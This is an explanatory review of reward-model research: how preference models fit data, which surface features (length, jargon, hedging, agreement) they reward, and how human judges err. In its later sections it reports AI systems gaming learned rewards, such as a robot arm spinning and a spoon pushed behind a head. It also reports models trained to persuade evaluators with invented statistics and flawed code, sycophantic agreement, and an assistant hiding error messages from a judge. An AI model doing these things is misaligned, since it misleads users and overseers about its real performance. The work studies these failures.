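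where p₊ is the share of winners that are y and p₋ is the share of losers that are y. An answer that makes up 6% of winners and 2% of losers gets a score of log 3, or 1.10. The score therefore measures how much more common an answer is among winners than among losers, whether it wins because of its value or its length.

Pukdee and colleagues warn that independence fails badly when someone produces the winner by editing the loser, and that the Bradley–Terry model may then be wrong for the data. But the model can still fit when independence fails. In the value-and-length example, the two answers always differ in value, so the winner and loser are not independent, yet the model fits exactly.

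If no scores can reproduce ω, training finds the closest approximation. As the proof shows, the average loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over all pairs, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true choice probability and the model's prediction. This divergence measures how far apart the two probabilities are, and each pair is weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The mix of pairs can therefore change the result even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a model can detect length but not value. With 900 ordinary pairs and 100 conflict pairs, the longer answer wins 82% of the time and the model learns a length weight of 1.52. With 500 of each, the longer answer wins half the time and the model learns a length weight of zero.

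They checked the theory on artificial data by adding cycles of preference that no scores could fit, chosen so that the best-fitting scores stayed the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached those best-fitting scores both with and without the cycles. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points without the cycles, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 with them, because more data could not remove the error that even the best-fitting scores leave.

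### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues trace the accuracy of a judge trained on limited data to two properties, one of which is the margin, the gap between the true scores of two answers. The judge ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin itself, so wider margins leave more room for error.

Connectivity describes how well the training comparisons constrain the comparisons that matter later. Take two scoring functions that the model could learn, and measure how much they disagree about the score gaps in the training pairs and in the test pairs. Connectivity is the lowest value, over all such functions, of

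λ = (mean squared disagreement on training pairs) / (mean squared disagreement on test pairs).

A low value means that two functions can nearly agree on all the training data and still make very different predictions on the test.

In the value-and-length example, the hardest functions to tell apart are those that differ by moving weight from value to length. Suppose one function gives value a weight of 2.20 and length a weight of 0, while another gives them 1.20 and 1.00. The two agree on every ordinary pair and differ by 2 on every conflict pair. If the test contains equal numbers of both kinds of pair, λ is twice the share of conflict pairs in the training data, so it is 0.2 for 100 conflict pairs among 1,000, 0.02 for 10, and zero for none. But if conflict pairs make up 10% of both the test and the training data, λ is 1. A test set taken from the same source as the training data therefore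 cannot reveal the weakness.

Their theorem combines the two properties. With high probability, and for any k above zero,

accuracy ≥ P(margin ≥ k) − D·C / (k²·λ).

Here D is a constant, and C grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks with the amount of data. Reducing λ from 0.2 to 0.02 makes the subtracted term ten times as large, and at λ = 0 there is no guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the true scores and that the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

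In experiments with 16 artificial items, Pukdee and colleagues widened the smallest margins by spacing the true scores evenly without changing their order. This raised accuracy substantially when there were few comparisons, but helped less as the number of comparisons grew. They also varied how they sampled the losers. Connectivity was about 3.3 when every item was equally likely to be the loser, 0.03 when the losers were nearly always poor items, and 0.006 when they were nearly always good ones. Accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low. High connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy, and choosing losers to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already wide.

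They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on UltraFeedback, with labels from a Skywork reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of HH and PKU-SafeRLHF to their focus on safety, since the test pairs come from UltraFeedback, which covers general requests. SHP has the narrowest margins but yields higher accuracy than both, which fits their theory. The evidence is thin, though, because there are only four datasets and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperforms HH with about a quarter of its connectivity. The absolute connectivity values are also hard to interpret, because training pairs with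 the same distribution as the test pairs should have a connectivity of 1, but UltraFeedback's own training pairs score 0.0009, lower than SHP's.

### High accuracy, poor behaviour

The damage can grow when a system optimises the learned reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) gave the first systematic demonstration of this in simulated control tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, which the researchers used to label pairs of attempts, so human error played no part in the main results. They trained a reward model on the labels, trained a robot to maximise the learned reward, and measured how well the robot did the real task.

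Reward models trained on 52,326 comparisons ranked 93% to 98% of unseen pairs correctly. But a Reacher robot trained on the learned reward succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for one trained on the true reward. It had learned to fold its arm and spin. The learned reward gave this behaviour 45.0 points and proper reaching only 3.4, so the robot was maximising its reward. Fast spinning was slightly correlated with success in the training data, but the robot spun much faster than any example there.

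The problem in the feeding task closely resembles that of missing conflict pairs. The robot should reduce the distance between the spoon and the person's mouth, but the reward model learned to reduce a signed difference, which becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth. In nearly all the attempts, the spoon approached from in front of the face, where the two measures agree. The data contained few if any attempts that continued behind the head, where the two measures disagree. The learned reward therefore favoured moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

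Tien and colleagues repeated the experiments, including one with a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, using different amounts of data. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs with the largest dataset, then the robot's success rate for each dataset size.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | 780 pairs | 7,140 pairs | 52,326 pairs | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
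| Feeding | 97.6% | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97% |
| HalfCheetah | 99.7% | 40% | 65% | 33% | 86% |

More data clearly helped in Feeding, though the robot still failed 40% of the time. It made little difference in Reacher or Itch Scratching. In a fifth task, Lunar Lander, the largest dataset raised the true reward from about −5,500 to −750, but training on the true reward achieved 179.

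HalfCheetah's reward model improved with more comparisons, although the success rates don't show it. With 780 pairs, the learned reward wrongly scored the robot trained on it above the one trained on the true reward. With 7,140 pairs it scored them about equally, and with 52,326 it scored the robot trained on the true reward much higher. The low final success rate therefore came from a failure to maximise the learned reward. Tien and colleagues attribute the better reward model to the simplicity of the task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. All these results are averages over three training runs, so small differences mean little.

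Removing input features that did not affect the true reward greatly improved performance on Reacher, but not on Feeding, where the misleading measure came from a relevant feature. Performance on Itch Scratching improved sharply when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had scratched the spot. The original inputs contained enough information to work this out, but the reward model had not learned to combine them.

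### Why low error does not guarantee low regret

Regret is the true reward that a system loses by maximising a learned reward instead of the true one. It can be high even if the learned reward has a low average error on the data, because optimisation changes which behaviour occurs. Suppose a reward model's scores are wrong by 0.01 points on average, and one kind of answer makes up a thousandth of the data. The scores for that kind could be 10 points too high, since 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. If a language model learned to write only such answers, the average error on its answers would be 10 points.

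A low average error therefore guarantees low regret only if the error is still small after allowing for how rare the optimised system's answers and the best possible answers are in the data. The penalty for drifting from the starting model makes this condition easier to meet, but with β at 0.05, an answer that becomes a thousand times as likely loses only about 0.35 points.

Length can cause the same problem even when the error is much smaller. With 100 conflict pairs, random error could still easily produce weights of a = 1.86 and b = 0.34. This model scores the better answer higher in every pair like those in the data. But if its score keeps rising with length at the same rate, it will score a worse answer higher when that answer is longer by six times the usual difference.

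Tien and colleagues found a similar reversal using EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on situations in the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but farther from it on situations that arose during optimisation (0.707 against 0.598).

Tien and colleagues tried two remedies without success. A penalty for leaving the training data did not help at any strength they tested, and the robot also found ways to exploit the penalty. They then ran 50 rounds in which they compared the robot's new attempts with each other and with the old ones, added the results to the data and continued training. The reward models still had low test error but produced poor behaviour, although Tien and colleagues describe this experiment as preliminary.

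Choosing comparisons more carefully has had some success. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks with misleading cues. In three tasks the cue, such as the goal's usual position or colour, holds in about 90% of training environments, so some of the data contradicts it. With ordinary comparisons, the reward model learned the cue on some random seeds and the goal on others.

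Chen and colleagues' method selects the attempts whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about the reward model, then places each one in a sorted list. In a task where the agent must cross a row of lava to a goal that is usually in one place, the average return rose from 3.5 to 7.2. In the other two tasks of this kind, it rose only from 10.6 to 11.5 and from 1.6 to 1.7. They ran each method with five seeds and call the statistical evidence for an improvement "not particularly strong". The method chooses from attempts that already exist, so it cannot produce a conflict pair if the cue and the goal are linked in all of them.

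## Which surface features learned judges follow

Long answers tend to be more complete, so a correlation between length and a reward model's score doesn't show that length itself raises the score. Researchers can test a feature's effect by changing only that feature in an answer and scoring both versions. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with users or flattering them.

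### Isolating one feature

They started from an answer by GPT-4o. To test length, they told the same model to make the answer longer and change nothing else, then to shorten the result again. They compared the long version with the re-shortened one rather than the original, because rewriting also introduces unrequested changes in wording, which the original lacks.

The researchers prepared 100 requests for each feature and collected three human judgements on each pair, taking the majority as the human choice. They recruited the judges for four of the features through Prolific. The requests for vagueness were technical questions about language-processing research, so three of the researchers judged those answers themselves. These judgements are less independent as a result.

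They used two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature;

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model and the human majority choose differently.

Ideally, a learned judge chooses the longer answer as often as people do, since people sometimes have good reason to prefer it. Matching that rate does not guarantee agreement, because two judges could each choose the longer answer half the time and still disagree on every pair.

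Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three chatbots acting as judges. The reward models had all learned from an earlier Skywork collection of about 80,000 pairs.

### Where models and people disagree

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. They disagreed least on lists, at 12.6% of pairs. The models chose the list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time.

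The models chose jargon in 47.5% of pairs and people chose it in 20.9%, and they disagreed on more than half the pairs. Two judges with these rates would disagree on 49% of pairs if their choices were unrelated. The models therefore chose jargon too often and failed to identify when people found it useful.

The models chose the vague version about 61% of the time and again disagreed with people on more than half the pairs. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague version is also a series of headed points, so the rewriting did not completely isolate vagueness. The models' preference for structure may explain part of the result.

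The reward models chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs. The chatbots chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human choices. The published agreement rates imply that the three judges were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. Three coin tosses all match 25% of the time, though the judges could also call a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. A model that disagrees with such a majority on one pair is not clearly wrong. But noise can't explain the gap between 60.1% and 33.7% on length, because random choices would move the human rate towards 50% and narrow the gap.

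Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly the difference in each feature correlated with the choice. The correlation averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model, so people slightly disfavoured these features while the model favoured them. They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations and ignores their signs.

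### Labels in the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data to find out where the models' preferences came from. When only one answer was structured, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the label favoured it 54.4% of the time.

They call these labels human, but the collection combines several datasets, and they do not report how many labels came from people. The 65.5% therefore describes the reward models' training data and may not reflect what people prefer. The answers in each pair also differ in many ways, so a structured answer may have won because it was more accurate.

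The training labels favoured jargon only slightly, yet the models chose it more than twice as often as people did on the rewritten pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that training can amplify a small imbalance, but they did not test this by training models on data with different imbalances. Their suggestion fits the earlier example, in which a model that detects length but not value gives length all the weight. Training the models further on pairs written to counteract each feature reduced the skews.

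### Length, before and after developers corrected for it

Length was the first surface feature that researchers studied in detail. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets and used each reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. The labels in the WebGPT dataset came from people, and those in Stack came from votes on a technical question site. For the third dataset, RLCD, a program produced better and worse answers by giving a model different instructions, such as an instruction to be unhelpful.

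Training made the answers longer on all three datasets. To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compared scores within each band before and after training. Any gain within a band must come mostly from something other than length. They then repeated the training with a reward that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length.

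| Dataset | Average length before and after, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the reward model | Win rate with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates compare each trained model with the starting model. The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one, which suggests that the learned reward added little that this test could detect. AI judges picked the winners, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that these judges may themselves favour long answers. However, the length-only model for WebGPT beat the starting model 56% of the time with answers averaging 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. Training on length must therefore have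 improved the answers in some way besides making them longer. The 2% for WebGPT is also uncertain, because few answers from before and after training fell into the same bands. The share was 15% when the researchers kept the trained model closer to the starting one.

The datasets favoured longer answers only slightly, yet the correlation between answer length and the reward models' scores was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The researchers then balanced the data so that longer answers won as often as shorter ones. On WebGPT, this changed the correlation to −0.13 but reduced pairwise accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing, so the reward model had apparently learned little besides length. On RLCD, balancing only reduced the correlation to 0.62, so it does not always remove the effect.

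Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length from their training data, and some newer models are biased against length instead. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four current reward models (three from the Skywork-V2 series) and an older, weaker one based on the DeBERTa network. For each school mathematics problem, they prepared a correct solution, a wrong solution of similar length and a padded correct solution. The first two types averaged under 190 words, and the padded solutions averaged 477.

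The DeBERTa model could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones at normal lengths, but it usually chose the correct solution when that solution was padded. Several newer models chose the correct solution less often once it was padded, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. On a general test set, though, the scores of one of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, rose with length (a correlation of 0.27, against 0.61 for DeBERTa). Some of this correlation may be justified, since longer answers to general requests may be better. But a single weight for length, like b in the earlier equation, cannot describe a model that penalises padding in mathematics and gives higher scores to longer answers elsewhere.

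### Hedging, position and the user's opinion

Fein and colleagues also put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. A good judge should score a correct answer higher without this hedge and a wrong answer higher with it. All five models scored wrong answers higher without it. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a language model on such scores could teach it to sound certain even when it is likely to be wrong.

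Every model also favoured some positions over others when the correct option moved between A and D in a multiple-choice list, with deviations between 2% and 28%.

One test of sycophancy added a suggested answer to the user's message. It used only questions on which the model scored the correct answer highest without the suggestion, so a lack of knowledge could not explain why a different answer scored highest with it.

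| Reward model | Agreement with a correct suggestion | Agreement with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 95.9% | 23.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.3% | 30.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84.0% | 43.1% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.6% | 58.3% |
| DeBERTa | 60.2% | 63.3% |

The three Skywork models were trained the same way, starting from different language models, and their agreement with wrong suggestions ranged from 24% to 43%. The comparisons therefore did not determine how much weight each model gave the user's opinion. AllenAI-Llama-8B agrees most often with correct suggestions, but among current models it also agrees most often with wrong ones.

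Some of these features are easy to locate inside a reward model. Before it outputs a score, the network turns the request and answer into a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues averaged h over verbose answers and over concise ones, and took the difference between the averages as the direction of length, p. After scaling p to length 1, they removed that direction from every answer:

h′ = h − (p · h) p.

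Removing the length direction cut the DeBERTa model's correlation between score and length on the general test set from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy over the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method reduced the effects of hedging in every model and of position in three. It did not work for sycophancy, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. In one test, the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to a mathematics problem, and removing the length direction raised the average share of correct picks only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

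### What reward models memorise

Rewriting experiments show what a trained model responds to. Verhoeven and colleagues instead examined which human choices a reward model can predict from general patterns and which it predicts correctly only after training on them. They trained a model on each of 25 overlapping subsets of PRISM and did the same with Community Alignment. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and left out of the other five. Each subset included either all of a person's pairs or none of them, so a model could not learn the person's tastes from their other choices when a pair was left out.

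They define counterfactual memorisation as

CM = P(correct | pair in the training data) − P(correct | pair held out),

where each term is the average probability that the models give to the recorded choice. Suppose someone preferred a one-word answer to a paragraph. If models give that choice a probability of 0.9 after training on it and 0.3 otherwise, its CM is 0.6. The models have memorised an exception that their general patterns would get wrong. A CM near zero can mean that the models predict the choice well in both cases or badly in both, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analysed the two terms separately.

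They then described each answer by 84 features, such as length and politeness, and measured how well the differences in these features between the two answers predicted these probabilities. Together with information about the users and the models that wrote the answers, the features explained 33% to 63% of the variation, depending on the dataset and the quantity being predicted.

Length and complexity mattered more for held-out pairs than for training pairs. On held-out pairs, the models tended to favour the longer or more complex answer, and they had to memorise the cases in which people chose the simpler one. In the PRISM pairs with the highest CM, the winning answer was typically brief, sometimes a single word. PRISM's 50-word limit therefore did not prevent the models from learning to favour length.

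Compliance followed the same pattern. The models easily predicted that people would choose answers that did what the user asked, but had to memorise the cases in which people preferred a refusal. Sycophancy had little effect overall. When only the winning answer accepted the user's framing without question, the models did worse on unseen pairs, so they had not learned a general preference for such answers.

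The models also memorised pairs in which the person had a strong preference. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this wasteful, because they think a model should handle obvious cases with general rules and save memorisation for subtle or controversial ones. They suggest that widening the score gap on easy pairs is a safe way to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss. For PRISM, the training objective may have contributed, because it took the size of the rating gap into account. But they found the same pattern in Community Alignment, where the objective did not include the strength of preference.

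### The style of one source

In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which models had written the two answers. The reward models were not given the names, but could distinguish the models by their writing style. They had learned to favour answers in the style of popular models, and were much less accurate on unseen pairs in which an unpopular model won. This preference raises accuracy on PRISM because popular models do win more often, but it is much less useful for judging a new model or choosing between two answers from the same model.

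Community Alignment has only one source of answers, so the reward models could not learn to judge answers by their source. They were much worse at predicting unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found that their English and their topics were no different from other participants'. They conclude that the models had memorised features of the recruitment round. But education and recruitment round almost always occur together here, as value and length do in ordinary pairs, so we can't tell from the data which one explains the models' worse predictions.

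Fein and colleagues tested whether their five reward models preferred particular styles. For each of 4,800 answers, they calculated how likely each of ten language models would have been to write it, compared with the other nine. The correlation between this likelihood and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. These correlations account for about 1% of the variation in the ranking of the rewards on average, and 4% to 16% for those individual models. The measure does not control for quality, so a reward model might favour a style partly because the answers in that style are better.

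Verhoeven and colleagues' results are also only associations. Their reward models had only 1 billion parameters, and five held-out runs per pair give a noisy estimate. A smaller set of runs with 3-billion-parameter models led to the same conclusions, but both sizes are well below those of leading reward models.

### Features that nobody named in advance

In the experiments on length and hedging, researchers could find only the effects they had thought to test. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that extracts features from the data without a list of candidates. It converts both answers in a pair to lists of numbers and subtracts one from the other. A network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild each difference from a few active features. Verhoeven and colleagues built a version with at most 32 features, about four of which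 are active for each pair. A language model reads the pairs in which a feature is strongest and describes what they have in common. Another language model then labels more pairs using that description, to check whether the description matches the feature.

This shows how the answers in a dataset differ and which differences sway the judges. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. One such concept is the use of several paragraphs and headers.

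Movva and colleagues also found that Arena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. A reward model that always favours compliance may therefore be reproducing the choices of the people it learned from, in which case predicting their votes more accurately would not correct it.

### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

Checking each pair for an unwanted feature may miss what a model will learn from all the pairs together. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, an open language model that its developers had trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The researchers asked it factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected with messages such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before training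 on comparisons and 32% of the time afterwards.

One explanation is that the labels reward agreement. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how biased labels could produce a reward that favours agreement, which further training then amplifies. Blank and colleagues looked for this bias and did not find it. By an AI judge's count, 5.9% of winning answers and 6.4% of losing ones agreed with the user's position. When only one of the two answers accepted a false claim by the user, that answer won 10.6% of the time. Only 11 examples in the dataset contained a factual correction by the user, and none showed the model accepting a mistaken correction.

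The difference came from the models that wrote the answers. In about half the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every winner and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every loser. On the same test, the large model gave in 22.5 times as often as the small one. A model trained on this half alone gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, so that the small model's answers won, the rate fell to 0.6%.

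The result of Pukdee and colleagues helps to explain this, because the score that best fits such data depends on how much more common an answer is among winners than among losers. When the large model writes every winner and the small one every loser, answers more typical of the large model score higher, and the traits that make them typical can include habits that can't be seen in any single pair. Training on the winning answers alone produced less than half the increase.

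Blank and colleagues then trained the model on answers from 15 other pairings. The log ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Larger models were often more sycophantic, so this ratio may partly reflect a difference in ability. Removing the 60,000 pairs that an automatic method linked most closely to sycophancy did not reduce the effect, and a random sample of about 75,000 pairs produced the full effect.

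No human judged the pairs in the two-model half, which were labeled by a rule about which model had written the answer. The experiments also cover only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy. They do suggest that using more than one source on each side can help. The developers of another open model, Tülu-3-8B, had taken answers from many models and let GPT choose the winners, and the sycophancy rate fell slightly during training on comparisons. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled.

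## When the human judgement itself follows the surface

A learned judge may favour long answers because the people who labelled its training data chose the better answers, which happened to be longer. But those people may also have preferred long answers to better ones. Conflict pairs, in which the better answer is the shorter one, correct the first problem but not the second, because people who prefer length pick the longer answer in those pairs too, and the model learns their mistake.

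In the earlier worked example, judges picked the better answer 90% of the time, whatever its length. Suppose they still do so in ordinary pairs but choose the longer answer in 60% of conflict pairs. Then

a + b = log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 and a − b = log(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41,

which gives value a weight of 0.90 and length a weight of 1.30. This is an accurate description of the judges. If length is worth nothing for these requests, though, the right weight for it is zero, and more labels of the same kind won't bring the estimate closer. With 1,000 comparisons, 100 of them conflict pairs, the 95% confidence interval for b runs from about 1.07 to 1.53. With 100,000 comparisons in the same proportions, it runs from 1.28 to 1.32.

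Pairwise accuracy can't reveal the problem either. On those 1,000 comparisons, a judge that follows only value agrees with 85% of the recorded choices, while one that follows only length agrees with 87%. Finding the fault requires a standard independent of those choices, such as an answer key or a record of later outcomes.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, compared their own careful checks with crowd workers' judgements. They told language models to answer in an assertive tone or an unsure tone, or gave them no special instruction, and hid these instructions from the workers. The workers marked each answer for seven kinds of error, including factual ones. The table leaves out refusals.

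| Tone of the answers | Share with factual errors, according to crowd workers | Share with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers' ranking is the reverse of the researchers'. The unsure answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers checked 300 answers across five instructions (two others varied how complex the language was), so each of their rates is based on about 60 answers at most. The gap between 20.3% and 24.6% could therefore be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be. The researchers also knew the hypothesis when they checked the answers, so their judgements are a less than ideal standard.

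A separate group of workers scored the answers for overall quality, and these scores correlated with ratings of assertiveness at 0.68. Good answers may sound more assertive, so this correlation alone doesn't show a bias. In an earlier experiment, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it far less. Workers in that experiment also saw answers written for a different request, and marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction, although neither depends on the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and then find errors to match it.

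### Agreement with the user

People may also reward an answer for sharing the user's opinion. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset using 23 features, then estimated a weight for each feature from the human choices. The features predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters did. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, but people also favoured truthful answers.

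They then tested 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowd workers without internet access chose between an answer that corrected the misconception with an explanation and a persuasive answer that agreed with it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. These workers were not the people who held the misconception, so a wish for flattery can't explain their mistakes. They couldn't tell which answer was true. The learned judge that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 made the same mistake, and scored the agreeing answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

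Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a more mixed pattern in a later study at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They point out that agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or the matter calls for some resistance. They had an AI grader label each user claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and score how far each answer agreed with it. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the share in which the less agreeable one was, in percentage points.

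| Claims by the user | HH | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. That fits HH, where the margin nearly disappears for invalid moral claims. It fits Arena poorly, because the margin there is larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Arena's annotators seem to prefer agreement for its own sake. If most users' claims in HH are valid, its annotators have good reason to prefer agreement, but a model trained on their choices may still learn to reward agreement even when the claim is invalid.

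The grader agreed with the majority vote of three of the researchers on 92% of test items, so its errors probably don't explain differences this large. But unlike the regression by Sharma and colleagues, the margins don't control for the answers' other properties, so some agreeable answers may have won because they were more detailed.

OpenAI encountered this problem in a released product. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse nearly anything users told it, including one user's claim to be a god. OpenAI withdrew the update after three days. Part of the training reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People who tried the update in a live comparison preferred it to the old version. Only expert testers reported that something felt off, and OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could have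 confirmed it.

### Errors that evaluators miss in limited time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) worried that training on fallible judgements would make wrong answers harder to catch. They used two tasks with answer keys. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They trained the models with rewards based on human judgement or an imitation of it, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

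| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval, in percentage points | Human error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

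The outputs barely became more correct. The trained model invented statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers, and its faulty programs passed the few simple tests the students wrote. Less effort doesn't explain the higher error rates, because the readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When models that Wen and colleagues trained on the answer key were wrong, they misled people far less often.

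Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training setup. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, by GPT-4o's assessment, and the reward model wasn't given the story. The language model therefore couldn't learn to be right and could only become more persuasive. Training on Arena preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72% when they used the full story, a newer language model and some reasoning before each answer. When they removed only the full story, accuracy stayed close to chance.

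The criticism undermines the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, at least for the question task. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They also found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems, but didn't test how much this mattered. The measurements of the human judges are still informative. Even before the model had any of this training, experienced readers with three minutes were wrong about 41% to 43% of the time on a question with two possible answers, compared with 50% for guessing. Labels collected this way contain little information about correctness, so training on them does little to teach a model to be correct.

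### Judges who see only part of what happened

Judges can't see some errors, however long they look. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You*, an AI assistant installs software, and the judge sees only the message log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the judge can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

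Suppose that not trying is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −3, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −4, because the user can't fix a problem they don't know about. A log that shows no error could come from either not trying or a hidden failure. The judge scores it by averaging the values of these two events, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each one is. If the judge thinks they are equally likely, the score is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−4) = −2. This is higher than −3, so under the Bradley–Terry model the judge prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 73% of the time. The judge would prefer the visible failure more often than not only if they thought a hidden failure was more than 75% likely.

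Too much suspicion also causes problems. If the judge assumes that silence means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to print long logs that the judge would rather not read, just to prove that an installation succeeded. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that when the behaviour that looks best to the judge is not truly the best, it must lead the judge to overestimate it more than the best behaviour would, or sacrifice real quality to avoid being underestimated, or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

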